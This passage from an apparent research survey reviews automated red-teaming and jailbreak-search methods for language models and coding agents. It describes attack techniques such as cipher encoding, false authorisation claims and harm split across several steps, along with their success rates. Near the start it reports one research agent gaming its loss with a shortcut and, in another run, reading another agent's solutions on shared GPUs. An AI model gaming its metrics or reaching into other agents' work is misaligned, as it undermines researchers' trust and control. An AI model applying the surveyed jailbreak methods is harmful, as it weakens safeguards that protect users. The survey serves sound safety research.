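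GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so the method could put the target into the starting suffix, which a model can easily repeat. Testing on new random targets did not expose the shortcut, because the method's loss was still only 0.04, compared with 0.26 for Claude's 82nd method. The shortcut was exposed by a different task, on Meta-SecAlign, where the method did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

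In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was working on the same GPUs, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

### AutoRISE

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) applies the same loop to jailbreaks in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.6 may edit only one Python file, which contains everything that shapes the attacks, including the prompt templates, the mix of techniques and the rules for choosing targets. A separate program runs the file for five minutes and scores the results.

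Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, assess each reply, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them agree. The overall score is

*S* = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets).

Success is the share of attempts that work, not the share of goals achieved. Diversity is the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, and novelty is the share of prompts that differ enough from those of the last three cycles. The last two terms measure how many harm categories and target models the successes cover. If half the attempts succeed, diversity is 0.4, novelty is 0.8 and the successes cover every category and target, the score is 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62.

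The agent keeps an edit only if the score rises. Novelty is measured against only the last three cycles, so a prompt from four cycles back can count as new again.

Besides the score, the agent receives success rates for each technique and target, the judges' reasons, and sample replies. It also keeps notes from one cycle to the next. If role play works on one model but fails on another, the agent can write a rule that stops sending role plays to the second model.

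Gautam and colleagues tested how much this freedom to edit the program matters. They ran 30 cycles against GPT-4.1 under each of three sets of rules, always starting from the same nine techniques.

| What the agent could change | Average success, cycles 18–30 | Highest success in one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and prompt templates, including new ones | 64% | 83% |
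| Anything in the file | 79% | 85% |

When the search could change only settings, it soon stopped improving. Each new template helped for only one or two cycles before the prompts became too similar again. The unrestricted agent wrote code that combined two or more of the starting techniques, and chose techniques according to the harm category. It beat the template version by 15 points on average but by only 2 points at the peak, so program edits seem to have made high success easier to sustain. Gautam and colleagues report only one run for each set of rules, so the gaps might change with repeated runs.

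They also used AutoRISE to build two sets of 200 prompts, both from attacks that had already succeeded. The first set came from attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its prompts succeeded in an average of 40.0% of attempts on five other models, compared with 23.0% for JBDistill-Bench, the strongest of eight existing prompt sets. Success rates varied widely by model, from 88% on GPT-4.1 mini to 21% on Grok 4 and 3% on GPT-5.2.

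The agent developed the second set by attacking GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where the starting techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time. This set succeeded in 12.2% of attempts on GPT-5.4, 26.8% on o4-mini and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which was not used in the search. It also did about twice as well as the first set on Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. Searching against harder targets had led the agent to attacks that worked on a wider range of models.

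Some of the comparisons with existing prompt sets mean little, because sets such as AdvBench contain plain harmful requests with no attack added. JBDistill-Bench is a fairer comparison, since it also selects effective prompts from earlier attacks. The two AutoRISE runs cost $116 in model calls and took about 15 hours.

### AgenticRed

AutoRISE repeatedly edits one program, while *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves a collection of them. Each candidate in AgenticRed is a complete red-teaming system, a program that determines when to call the attacker model, the target and the judge, and how to use their outputs.

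The search starts with an archive of two systems. One has a model criticise and revise its own attempts. The other generates lines of reasoning for the attacker to follow, ranks them by the judge's confidence that the resulting attack worked, and refines the best ones. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new systems. The program tests them on a small set of harmful requests, then tests the best one more fully and adds only that one to the archive. It also stores failed prompts so that later systems can avoid repeating them.

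The table compares the best evolved systems with two earlier methods on HarmBench requests.

| Target model | AgenticRed | Adversarial Reasoning | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 96% | 60% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 98% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 100% | 80% | 83% |

The evolved systems also worked on commercial models without redesign. In the 2026 tests, they succeeded on all requests to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, 88% to GPT-5.2, 60% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fewer than half to Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming's rates, which Yuan and colleagues took from another paper, were 95.5% on GPT-5.1, 75.5% on GPT-5.2 and 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

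An evolved system can keep attacking until the judge marks a reply as a success, so these rates depend on the judge as well as on the attacks. Yuan and colleagues had 200 replies checked by people, who agreed with 91% of the successes the judge marked. But the judge also marked a quarter of the replies that people considered harmless as successes, so a system that stops at the first marked success may sometimes stop at a harmless reply. The reported success rate against Llama 2 7B was 96%, but its replies averaged only 0.58 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale.

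Like the agents in *Claudini*, AgenticRed relied on its starting material. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two starting systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The search also produced weaker systems when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer. Switching to a weaker attacker model mattered less, and the evolved systems still beat the earlier methods.

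### Agent Hacks Agents

A working attack program doesn't show why it works, so if it later fails against an updated model, a developer can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the program no longer exploits it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, therefore search for explanations, which they call vulnerability concepts. Each concept records how an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would disprove the explanation. For example, one concept is that a coding agent may accept a series of harmless-looking edits that together remove a security check.

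The targets were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents in everyday use. They ran on MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and they acted without asking a person for approval. Combining the two agents, three models and three sets of test tasks gave 18 settings. The results apply to these setups, not to the products as most people use them.

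In each setting, a research agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 conducts the search. One sub-agent writes a hypothesis and states what would refute it, then another writes the attack. After the attack runs, a third compares the target's actions with the hypothesis and marks it confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. An attack that succeeds for a reason other than the one hypothesized doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Every ten rounds, a fourth sub-agent checks for score gaming, vague hypotheses and neglected kinds of harm.

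A concept counts only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from an attack that caused the intended harm, and a confidence of at least 0.6. With *C* confirmations and *F* falsifications, the confidence is

(*C* + 1) / (*C* + *F* + 2).

Inconclusive results don't enter the formula.

| Confirmations | Falsifications | Confidence | Does the concept count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | No, too few confirmations |
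| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | No, confidence too low |
| 4 | 2 | 0.63 | Yes |

The 18 searches produced 117 counted concepts, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The two largest are false claims of authorisation, which appeared in 15 of the 18 settings and account for 29 concepts, and harm split across several steps, with 23. Each setting had its own search, so similar concepts can count more than once.

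To test whether the concepts work again, a model read each held-out case, chose one concept and wrote a single attack, with no retries. In total across the 18 settings, 97 of the 117 concepts (83%) succeeded on at least one held-out case. One success is a low bar for a concept that the model chose often, such as one that succeeded on 17 of the 50 cases for which the model chose it. A concept that the model never chose had no chance to succeed.

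The success rate per case is more informative. Mao and colleagues compared their concepts with what five earlier methods had saved from their own searches, again allowing one attack per case. They also replayed the attacks published with the test tasks. AutoRISE was the strongest of the five earlier methods. The table gives averages over both coding agents and all three models.

| Test tasks | Agent Hacks Agents | AutoRISE | Published attacks |
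|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard (several user messages) | 76.1% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn (prompt injection) | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap (both kinds) | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

The concepts did better than AutoRISE on average, but the published attacks, which needed no new search, also beat AutoRISE and roughly matched the concepts on DTap. Automated search doesn't always improve on attacks already written for the task.

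Part of Agent Hacks Agents' lead over the other four methods came from using a stronger model to search for attacks, since the others used Qwen 3.7 Max. When it also used Qwen, against DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code, it tied for first on AgentHazard with 70.0%. It led by 10.7 points on AgentDyn, but by only one case out of 98 on DTap.

Removing parts of the system showed that success during the search poorly predicts success on held-out cases. For MiniMax M2.7 in Claude Code on AgentHazard, removing the regular audits lowered the success rate only from 74.0% to 72.5% during the search, but from 75.6% to 57.8% on held-out cases. Dropping the requirement to state what would refute a hypothesis lowered held-out success by an average of 13.4 points across all settings.

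The explanations also helped with repairs. Mao and colleagues wrote one patch for each family, such as checking authorisation before a sensitive action. Together the patches cut the success rate of the AgentHazard attacks from 76% to 35%. The best general defence, a model that screens incoming messages, cut it to 49%. Mao and colleagues replayed the same attacks after patching, so an attacker who adapted to the patches might succeed more often.

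### New attacks or better versions of known ones

*Claudini* reports that its research agent produced no fundamentally new algorithms. The paper suggests that the set-up may be partly responsible, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person would try out smaller pieces first. It treats its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. The task also limited the search to one class of attack, optimised suffixes, although many of the suffixes that worked on Meta-SecAlign contained fragments resembling human-written injections.

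Gautam and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent editing code can find techniques that no fixed method could express. They describe two techniques the agent invented in its search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. One teaches the model a cipher through examples and then makes the request in that cipher. The other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the request. Together they produced 97% of that search's successes.

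Both look like stronger versions of known techniques. The nine starting techniques already included encoding tricks and misleading examples, and researchers had published attacks of both kinds by 2024. In the search against the four easier models, 90% of successes came from three of the starting techniques. However, the agent switched to different attack classes when the first ones failed, without being told which technique to use, which a search confined to rewording role plays could not have done.

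Yuan and colleagues describe the strategies in their best system as emergent and not just recombined from the archive. But the strategies they name come from published research. One rejects replies that contain refusal phrases, and another combines halves of successful prompts, as a genetic algorithm does. They also acknowledge that the designs converged. In ten generations against Llama 2 7B, every new system used attack templates and genetic operators, and eight suppressed refusals. They attribute this to the designer model's training on existing red-teaming papers, and say it prevents the discovery of novel attacks.

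Mao and colleagues test whether a mechanism recurs, not whether it is new to the field, and their families include familiar ones such as fictional framing and false authority. In some rounds, the goal is a new mechanism, and the sub-agent that writes the hypothesis sees only the number of existing concepts and the harm categories that have already had a success. Hiding the descriptions is meant to stop it from copying earlier ideas, but it can still propose anything its model learned in training.

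## Giving the search knowledge at the start

Most designers give a search extra knowledge, which can be about attack techniques, the subject area where harm might occur, or the particular target. Mao and colleagues instead hid earlier findings from their search in some rounds.

In the bookshop example, a designer may know a useful technique, such as role play, which often gets past refusals. The designer may also know something about the subject, such as that a question about who inherits the house can give away a detective novel's ending. A search usually has to learn facts about the target from the target's replies, such as that this assistant refuses customers who haven't finished the book.

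Each kind of knowledge can enter a search in four ways.

| Knowledge of | Seeds | Instructions | Mutation rules | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | A role play that worked elsewhere | Advice to try false authority | A rule that adds a persona | Strategies saved from earlier searches |
| The subject | A list of questions that give away endings | An account of what counts as a spoiler | A rule that swaps one clue for another | Clues that gave away other novels |
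| The target | Attacks that worked on an older version | A warning that direct questions fail | A rule that drops personas the assistant refuses | Lessons from this search's refusals |

How knowledge enters the search affects how strongly it influences the results. Later rounds can abandon a seed or overwrite a memory, but an instruction affects every attack the attacker model writes, and a mutation rule limits which changes are possible. EvoFlint used both seeds, which were versions of published attacks, and a memory of what the target refused.

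### Libraries of attack techniques

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took its techniques from ordinary chatbot users who attacked the models without being asked to. Researchers read about 200 of these users' adversarial prompts and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the known tactics in about 16,850 prompts and described new ones. This produced about 105,000 descriptions, which fell into roughly 5,700 clusters. The new tactics included opening with a content warning and hiding the harm in humour.

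To attack a model, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random, and a language model rewrites a harmful request to use them. Two filters discard rewrites that are off topic or have lost the request's harmful intent. WildTeaming does not use the target's replies to improve later attacks.

In 2024 tests on 159 HarmBench requests to GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded at least once on 79.9% and PAIR on 78.6%. The gap was wider when each method had 30 tries to find several different attacks on the same request. Averaged over targets of one to five different attacks, the success rate was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. WildTeaming's library therefore seems to help more with finding further attacks than with finding the first. But PAIR also searches differently, by repeatedly revising earlier attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect. The test also counted attacks as different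 if their embeddings were far enough apart, which rewording alone can achieve.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds its own library of strategies. The program first attacks a model with 50 harmful requests, without using any strategies, and records each prompt, reply and score. It then compares pairs of records. If one prompt scored higher, a language model describes what that prompt did differently, and the description becomes a strategy in the library.

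AutoDAN-Turbo files each strategy under the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When a target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that most improved on such replies. For example, if claiming to have finished the novel once turned a refusal into a discussion of the suspects, the program would suggest the same claim after a similar refusal.

With a finished library, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries per success on eight models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. These figures exclude the queries used to build the library. After the warm-up, the program made five rounds of attacks on HarmBench's 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts per request in each round, or as many as 300,000 in all. The main test used the same 400 requests, although Liu and colleagues report that success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

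The effort of building a strategy library is easier to justify if other searches can reuse it. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking Llama 2 7B Chat, then gave it to seven attacker models, each of which attacked seven targets. Letting the search add new strategies raised success by at most 4.9 percentage points over the fixed library. The original strategies evidently weren't specific to Llama 2, but no run started with an empty library, so the test doesn't show how much those strategies contributed.

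### Removing the library

Mastermind, the method in Li, He and colleagues' *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), attacks over whole conversations, using a library of strategies. To build the library, a planner model writes a plan for each of 200 practice requests, and an executor model carries it out against Llama 3.3 70B. If the plan fails, the planner works out why and revises it. If it succeeds, another model describes the strategy without mentioning the request's topic. The program then merges nearly identical strategies. Li, He and colleagues also ran the search without the library.

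For a new request, Mastermind looks up combinations of strategies that worked on similar requests and improves them with a genetic algorithm. It represents each combination as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per strategy. If the bookshop library holds four strategies (posing as an editor, beginning with the clues, claiming to have read the book, and asking for corrections to a draft), each combination is a row of four digits.

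- The parent 1100 poses as an editor and begins with the clues.
- The parent 0110 begins with the clues and claims to have read the book.
- Crossover takes each digit from either parent at random, and might produce 1110.
- Mutation might flip the last digit, giving 1111, which uses all four strategies.

The planner turns the result into a plan, and its fitness is the highest rating any reply receives. As in Mitra's method, every mutation changes the strategy, not just the wording.

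In January 2026, Mastermind was tested on 200 HarmBench requests across 15 models and had an average success rate of 87%, compared with 70% for X-Teaming. Its lowest rate was 60%, on GPT-5, where X-Teaming's was 44%. Li and colleagues then added Mastermind's parts one at a time and tested each version on GPT-5 with 50 requests.

| Version | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Executor alone | 30% |
| With the planner | 46% |
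| With a controller that checks replies and orders retries | 56% |
| With the library | 66% |

By this measure, the library adds 10 points, or five requests out of 50. In another test, which varied the library's size, success rose from about 36% with no strategies to 66% with all of them. The two figures for Mastermind without a library differ by 20 points, perhaps because the 36% version also lacked some of the replanning. The library's contribution could therefore be from 10 to 30 points. Emptying the library also leaves the genetic algorithm nothing to recombine, so part of the gain may come from the extra search.

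Changing the planner made at least as much difference. On GPT-5, Mastermind succeeded on about 65% of requests with DeepSeek V3 as the planner and about 30% with Llama 3.3 70B. Evidently, a library of strategies helps little if the planner can't turn them into a good plan.

### Learning which techniques to choose

Another way to test a library is to keep it and change how the program chooses from it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with WildTeaming's data, which contains about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. Pairing each request with each tactic gives about 672 million combinations, far too many to try.

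WildTeaming picks a pair at random. Adaptive Instruction Composition draws 500 random pairs and uses a small neural network to predict how well each will work and how uncertain that prediction is. It then draws a score for each pair from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and standard deviation, and tries the pair with the highest score. The program therefore keeps testing pairs with uncertain predictions, even if their predicted means are lower. For example, a pair with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score higher than a pair with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05 about 31% of the time.

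After each attempt, the network learns from the judge's verdict. The program never reuses a pair that has succeeded, so the network has to apply what it learned to similar pairs.

In April 2026, Zymet and colleagues tested each way of choosing with 10,000 attempts on each of three open models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of different harmful requests among the successes.

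| Target model | Random choice | Learned choice, more exploration | Learned choice, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Learning which pairs to choose helped on every model, even though the library was the same. But with less exploration, the search mostly found more ways to make the same requests. On Llama 3 70B, it had five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 1.2 times as many different requests. More exploration lowered the success rate but covered more requests, so it would suit a developer who wants to map a model's weaknesses.

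The network begins with no knowledge of the target, so everything it learns comes from the search. To test how much of this was specific to one model, Zymet and colleagues trained a network on one target and used it unchanged on another. With less exploration, the network trained on Mistral 7B succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama 3 itself. Slightly less than half of the gain over random choice therefore came from what the network had learned that applied to both models. Nearly everything transferred in the other direction, where a network trained on Llama 3 succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral, compared with 56.7% for one trained on Mistral itself. What a network learns from a well-defended model seems to work on a weaker one, but a network attacking the stronger model still has to learn much from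 that model directly.

### Changing only the building blocks

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, a 2026 study of Llama 3 8B Instruct, uses a genetic program to assemble attacks from four types of building block: phrases, blocks of tokens, separators and target instructions. When a block of tokens repeatedly scores well, the program saves it as a named phrase that later attacks can use whole. The program doesn't use gradients or a helper model, which would bring knowledge from its own training.

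The study ran six experiments that differed only in the pool of building blocks, and found that the pool's composition mattered more than its size. With a curated pool of 5,000 tokens, the search promoted 40 blocks and covered 53.3% of the attack category that the study calls token exploits. With a random pool of the same size, it promoted none.

The pool also affected what kind of attack the search found. Most of the promoted blocks were fragments of program code and web markup, which the study interprets as a sign that Llama 3's safety training interacts with what the model learned from code. That may be right, but the search could promote only what was in its pool. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random draw of 5,000 has only about a 4% chance of including any particular token. The random pool may have failed because it lacked the useful fragments, or because it held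 too few of them to combine. A developer who saw only that run could easily have concluded that Llama 3 had no weakness of this kind.

### Telling the search what harm to look for

Subject knowledge often enters the search through the instructions that tell the attacker model what harm to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length and whether they defined harm. In an experiment published in November, they then varied the instructions but kept the attacker model and search method the same.

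The instruction sets started as five texts that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute wrote for human red-teamers. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each text for three subjects (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, giving 45 sets in all. The low level named only the subject, such as physical harm. The medium level named a part of it, such as loss of life, and the high level added one particular harm, such as instructions for making a named poison.

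GLM-4.7-Flash then wrote 100 attacks for each set, and PAIR refined them against five open-weight targets: three Mistral models, GLM-4.7-Flash itself and a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the replies from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or higher counted as a success. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Subject | Low specificity | Medium | High |
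|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, success was lowest at medium specificity, but it rose again at high specificity only for psychological harm. For the other two subjects, success fell with each increase in specificity. Results also varied by target. On GLM-5.2, attacks about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time at low specificity, 5.1% at medium and 5.3% at high. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a grave harm triggers the model's refusals, while a broad instruction lets the attacker model choose requests that seem less suspicious.

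That freedom also complicates the comparison, because an attacker model that can choose any physical harm can avoid the best-defended ones. A higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that the broad instruction is better at finding a particular weakness, and it might never lead to a question about poisons, for example. At high specificity, the success rates might also have been higher or lower if Feffer and colleagues had picked a different harm for each subject.

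Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker model a pattern to imitate, whereas a definition draws a boundary that may prompt refusals. Success rates also varied with length, at 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones.

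These last results are observational. Feffer and colleagues assigned the subject and the specificity, but the examples, definitions and length came with the original texts. The overall success rate of about 17.2% fits two of the five texts having examples and two having definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two texts and three others, which also differ in tone, rules and much else. The thousands of attacks make the average for each text more precise, but there are still only five texts. To test the effect of examples properly, a researcher would have to compare the same text with and without them.

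The evidence is firmer for the choice of subject, which mattered almost as much as the choice of target. In the study's statistical model, a typical change of subject multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The main patterns also held when an unnamed commercial model served as the attacker and when it served as a target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming report describes a model's weaknesses only relative to the instructions for the red-teaming, and can't rule out harms that those instructions didn't mention.

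### Expert knowledge

Naming a subject gives the search little knowledge of it, since anyone can ask for dangerous medical advice. A pharmacist knows that a dose that is safe for most adults can harm someone with kidney failure, and can use this to write an ordinary question to which a fluent, polite answer would be dangerous. Nothing in such a question would trigger a refusal. The judge needs the same knowledge, or it will mark the dangerous answer as harmless and the search will drop the question.

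*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses clinical knowledge to write test scenarios and to score the models' answers. Its taxonomy has nine categories, such as clinical accuracy, medical errors and privacy, and more than 150 subdomains. These guide the writing of realistic clinical scenarios, which are then altered by adversarial mutations. The framework scores answers on a seven-dimension rubric drawn from clinical, ethical and regulatory guidance. The paper tests eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

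This design compares models, so it doesn't measure what the clinical material added to the search. A controlled test would run the same search twice with the same attacker model and query budget, once with scenarios from clinicians and once with scenarios from a general-purpose model. Clinicians would then judge both sets of replies without knowing which search produced them. Feffer and colleagues' study can't replace this test because it kept the attacker's expertise fixed.

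### What knowledge saves and what it hides

Giving a search knowledge at the start saves effort. AutoDAN-Turbo needed far fewer queries once it had a library, and the agents in *Claudini* reached much lower losses when they started with 33 published methods instead of one.

The risk is that the search finds only the attacks its designers expected. When Zymet and colleagues grouped their successful attacks on Llama 3 70B, they found 14 topics and nine families of tactics, including fiction, role play and obfuscation. These matched the categories already in WildTeaming's data. The search showed which known attacks work on Llama 3, which is useful for repairs, but it had little chance of finding a class of attack missing from the library.

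Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, argue that seed instructions limit the variety of attacks. They replace the seeds with personas and a step that refines weak prompts, and report higher success rates than earlier methods in tests on eight models. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) keeps seeds but has a language model write them from the goal alone, so the same procedure works for goals that nobody prepared for. Both approaches remove the need for handwritten examples, but they make the search depend on the language model's existing knowledge. Personas also give the search some starting knowledge, though it is less specific than a sample attack.

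The timing may also matter. Liu and colleagues added seven human-designed strategies to AutoDAN-Turbo, either at the start or after 3,000 iterations without a new strategy. In 2024 tests with two attacker models and two targets, adding them early raised success by 0.6 to 2.0 points, while adding them late raised it by 4.2 to 8.1. They attribute the difference to the full library, which offers more strategies to combine with the new ones.

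The largest of these gains, from a success rate of 73.8% to 81.9% on GPT-4 Turbo, is doubtful. The paper's main results give 83.8% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 73.8% figure, which would turn the gain into a small loss. The other three comparisons still favour adding the strategies late.

The same experiment offers some evidence that giving a search strategies at the start doesn't confine it to them. AutoDAN-Turbo searches that received the seven strategies ended with seven to nine more than searches that received none, so they seem to have found about as many of their own. A fixed pool is more restrictive, because WildTeaming can only recombine the tactics in its library, and the genetic program can only assemble the tokens it was given.

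## Using several attackers at once

Researchers use the word "multi-agent" for at least four ways of organising an attack.

| Arrangement | In the bookshop | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Roles divided within one attack | One model plans the conversation, another talks to the assistant and a third scores the replies | Each model concentrates on one job |
| Independent attackers in parallel | Four customers try separately and never compare notes | More attempts in less time |
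| Attackers that share findings | Four customers tell one another what the assistant refused | Nobody repeats a failure, and several people can back up one story |
| Simulated people | One model writes as a teacher, then as a reader who lost the book | Requests the model wouldn't write in its usual voice |

(In self-play, such as GPT-Red's, the attacker and defenders are opponents, so it doesn't belong here.)

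One attacker with the same budget could do most of this. It could do the four jobs in turn, make four attempts in sequence, keep notes on its failures or play four different people. It would take longer than attackers working in parallel, and it would need several accounts to make the target believe that several people independently want the same thing.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on defending against requests split into pieces, proves that coordinated attackers with a shared goal and a shared public history are equivalent to one attacker who chooses all their messages. If three attackers each have four possible messages, the equivalent single attacker controls all three identities and has 4³ = 64 combinations to choose from. The proof doesn't address how well a language model would choose among them on a limited budget, which only experiments can show.

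### X-Teaming

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divide one conversational attack among four roles. The target still talks to only one person.

1. The planner, GPT-4o, writes 50 plans for a goal in five sets of ten. It sees earlier plans while writing new ones, which helps it avoid repetition. Each plan has a persona, a setting, an approach and an outline of the conversation. The program picks ten plans at random and tries each in a separate conversation.
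2. The attacker, Qwen2.5 32B, writes the next message using the plan, the conversation so far and the earlier scores.
3. The verifier, also GPT-4o, rates the reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. A 5 ends the attack as a success. If the rating is at least as high as in the previous phase of the plan, the attacker moves on to the next phase.
4. If the rating falls, the prompt optimiser rewrites the message. It uses TextGrad, a method in which a language model criticises a text and then revises it accordingly. The optimiser tries up to four times, and the attacker's history keeps only the best version.
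5. If the plan runs out before the limit of seven messages, the planner extends it without changing the persona or the setting.

In April 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested the system on HarmBench requests and compared the results with ActorAttack's.

| Target model | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 68.6% |
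| Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9%* | 66.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.2%* | – |

\* With all 50 plans, ten messages per conversation and five optimiser attempts.

These rates are based on different numbers of attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that X-Teaming's usual rate is for success within ten attempts, while ActorAttack's is for success within three. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, X-Teaming had up to 50 plans and led by only 1.4 points.

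Rahman and colleagues also varied parts of the system, using a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist ActorAttack.

- **Plans:** Without the optimiser, success rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40, and 50 plans brought no further gain.
- **Messages:** With 10 plans and no optimiser, success rose from 19.5% with two messages to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten.
- **Optimiser attempts:** With 10 plans and seven messages, success was 70.7% with no attempts, 92.7% with one, 97.6% with two and 90.2% with three or four.

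The percentages fit a set of 41 requests, so the drop from 97.6% to 90.2% is only three requests and could easily be chance. The gain from the first optimiser attempt is nine requests. Each rewrite uses one of the seven messages, so the optimiser doesn't get extra calls to the target within a conversation, and the gain must come from using those calls better.

X-Teaming has done much worse on later models. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran it on a controlled budget against models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, where it succeeded on 3.1%, 32.7% and 40.3% of requests, respectively. Crescendo, which has no planner and follows a single strategy, succeeded on 30.8%, 25.2% and 62.9%. The budget explains some of X-Teaming's decline. On GPT-5, its success rate was 56.6% with restarts and up to 50 exchanges, but 31.8% with no restarts and ten exchanges. X-Teaming also did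 poorly on GPT-5.4 in EvoFlint's tests.

### Whether X-Teaming's attacks are varied

Rahman and colleagues measured variety by the distance between embeddings, so a higher score means more variety. X-Teaming's plans scored 0.70 and ActorAttack's scored 0.28. For successful messages with the same goal, X-Teaming scored 0.47 and ActorAttack scored 0.29.

The first comparison makes the methods look more different than they are, because X-Teaming's plans describe a persona, a setting and an approach, whereas the ActorAttack texts name only an actor and its relationship to the goal. Two personas can also have very different embeddings but be used for the same trick. In the bookshop example, a film director and a museum curator could both claim to need the ending for their work.

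Zhang and colleagues found that the variety in X-Teaming's prompts mostly disappears as the conversations go on. They compared prompts from separate runs with the same goal, using a similarity score where lower means more varied. On Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's first messages scored 0.756 and Crescendo's 0.784. Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations converge on the harmful request itself.

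Training models to resist X-Teaming and ActorAttack provides better evidence that the two methods find different attacks. Rahman and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B on conversations from each method, replacing the harmful replies with refusals.

| Safety training | X-Teaming's success | ActorAttack's success |
|---|---|---|
| None from either method | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| ActorAttack conversations | 77.4% | 8.8% |
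| X-Teaming conversations | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each training set helped mainly against the method that produced it. The X-Teaming set was several times larger but protected less against ActorAttack than ActorAttack's own set did, so size alone can't explain the pattern. The two methods' conversations may differ in style as well as in how the attacks work. Still, a developer who trained only on ActorAttack's conversations would have gained almost no protection against X-Teaming.

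### Simulated people

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends RainbowPlus, the archive method that keeps several prompts in each cell. RainbowPlus gives the attacker model a risk category and an attack style, and *Persona Teaming* adds a persona for it to write as. Only one model writes the attacks, so this tests varied instructions rather than several agents.

Personas are either experts or ordinary users. Experts have a profession, skills and a motive, and the two fixed experts are a political strategist and a historical revisionist. Ordinary users have details such as age, religion and wealth, and the two fixed users are a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The program can also generate a new persona to suit each prompt. A language model then rates how well the new and current personas fit the prompt, and the program keeps the one with the higher rating.

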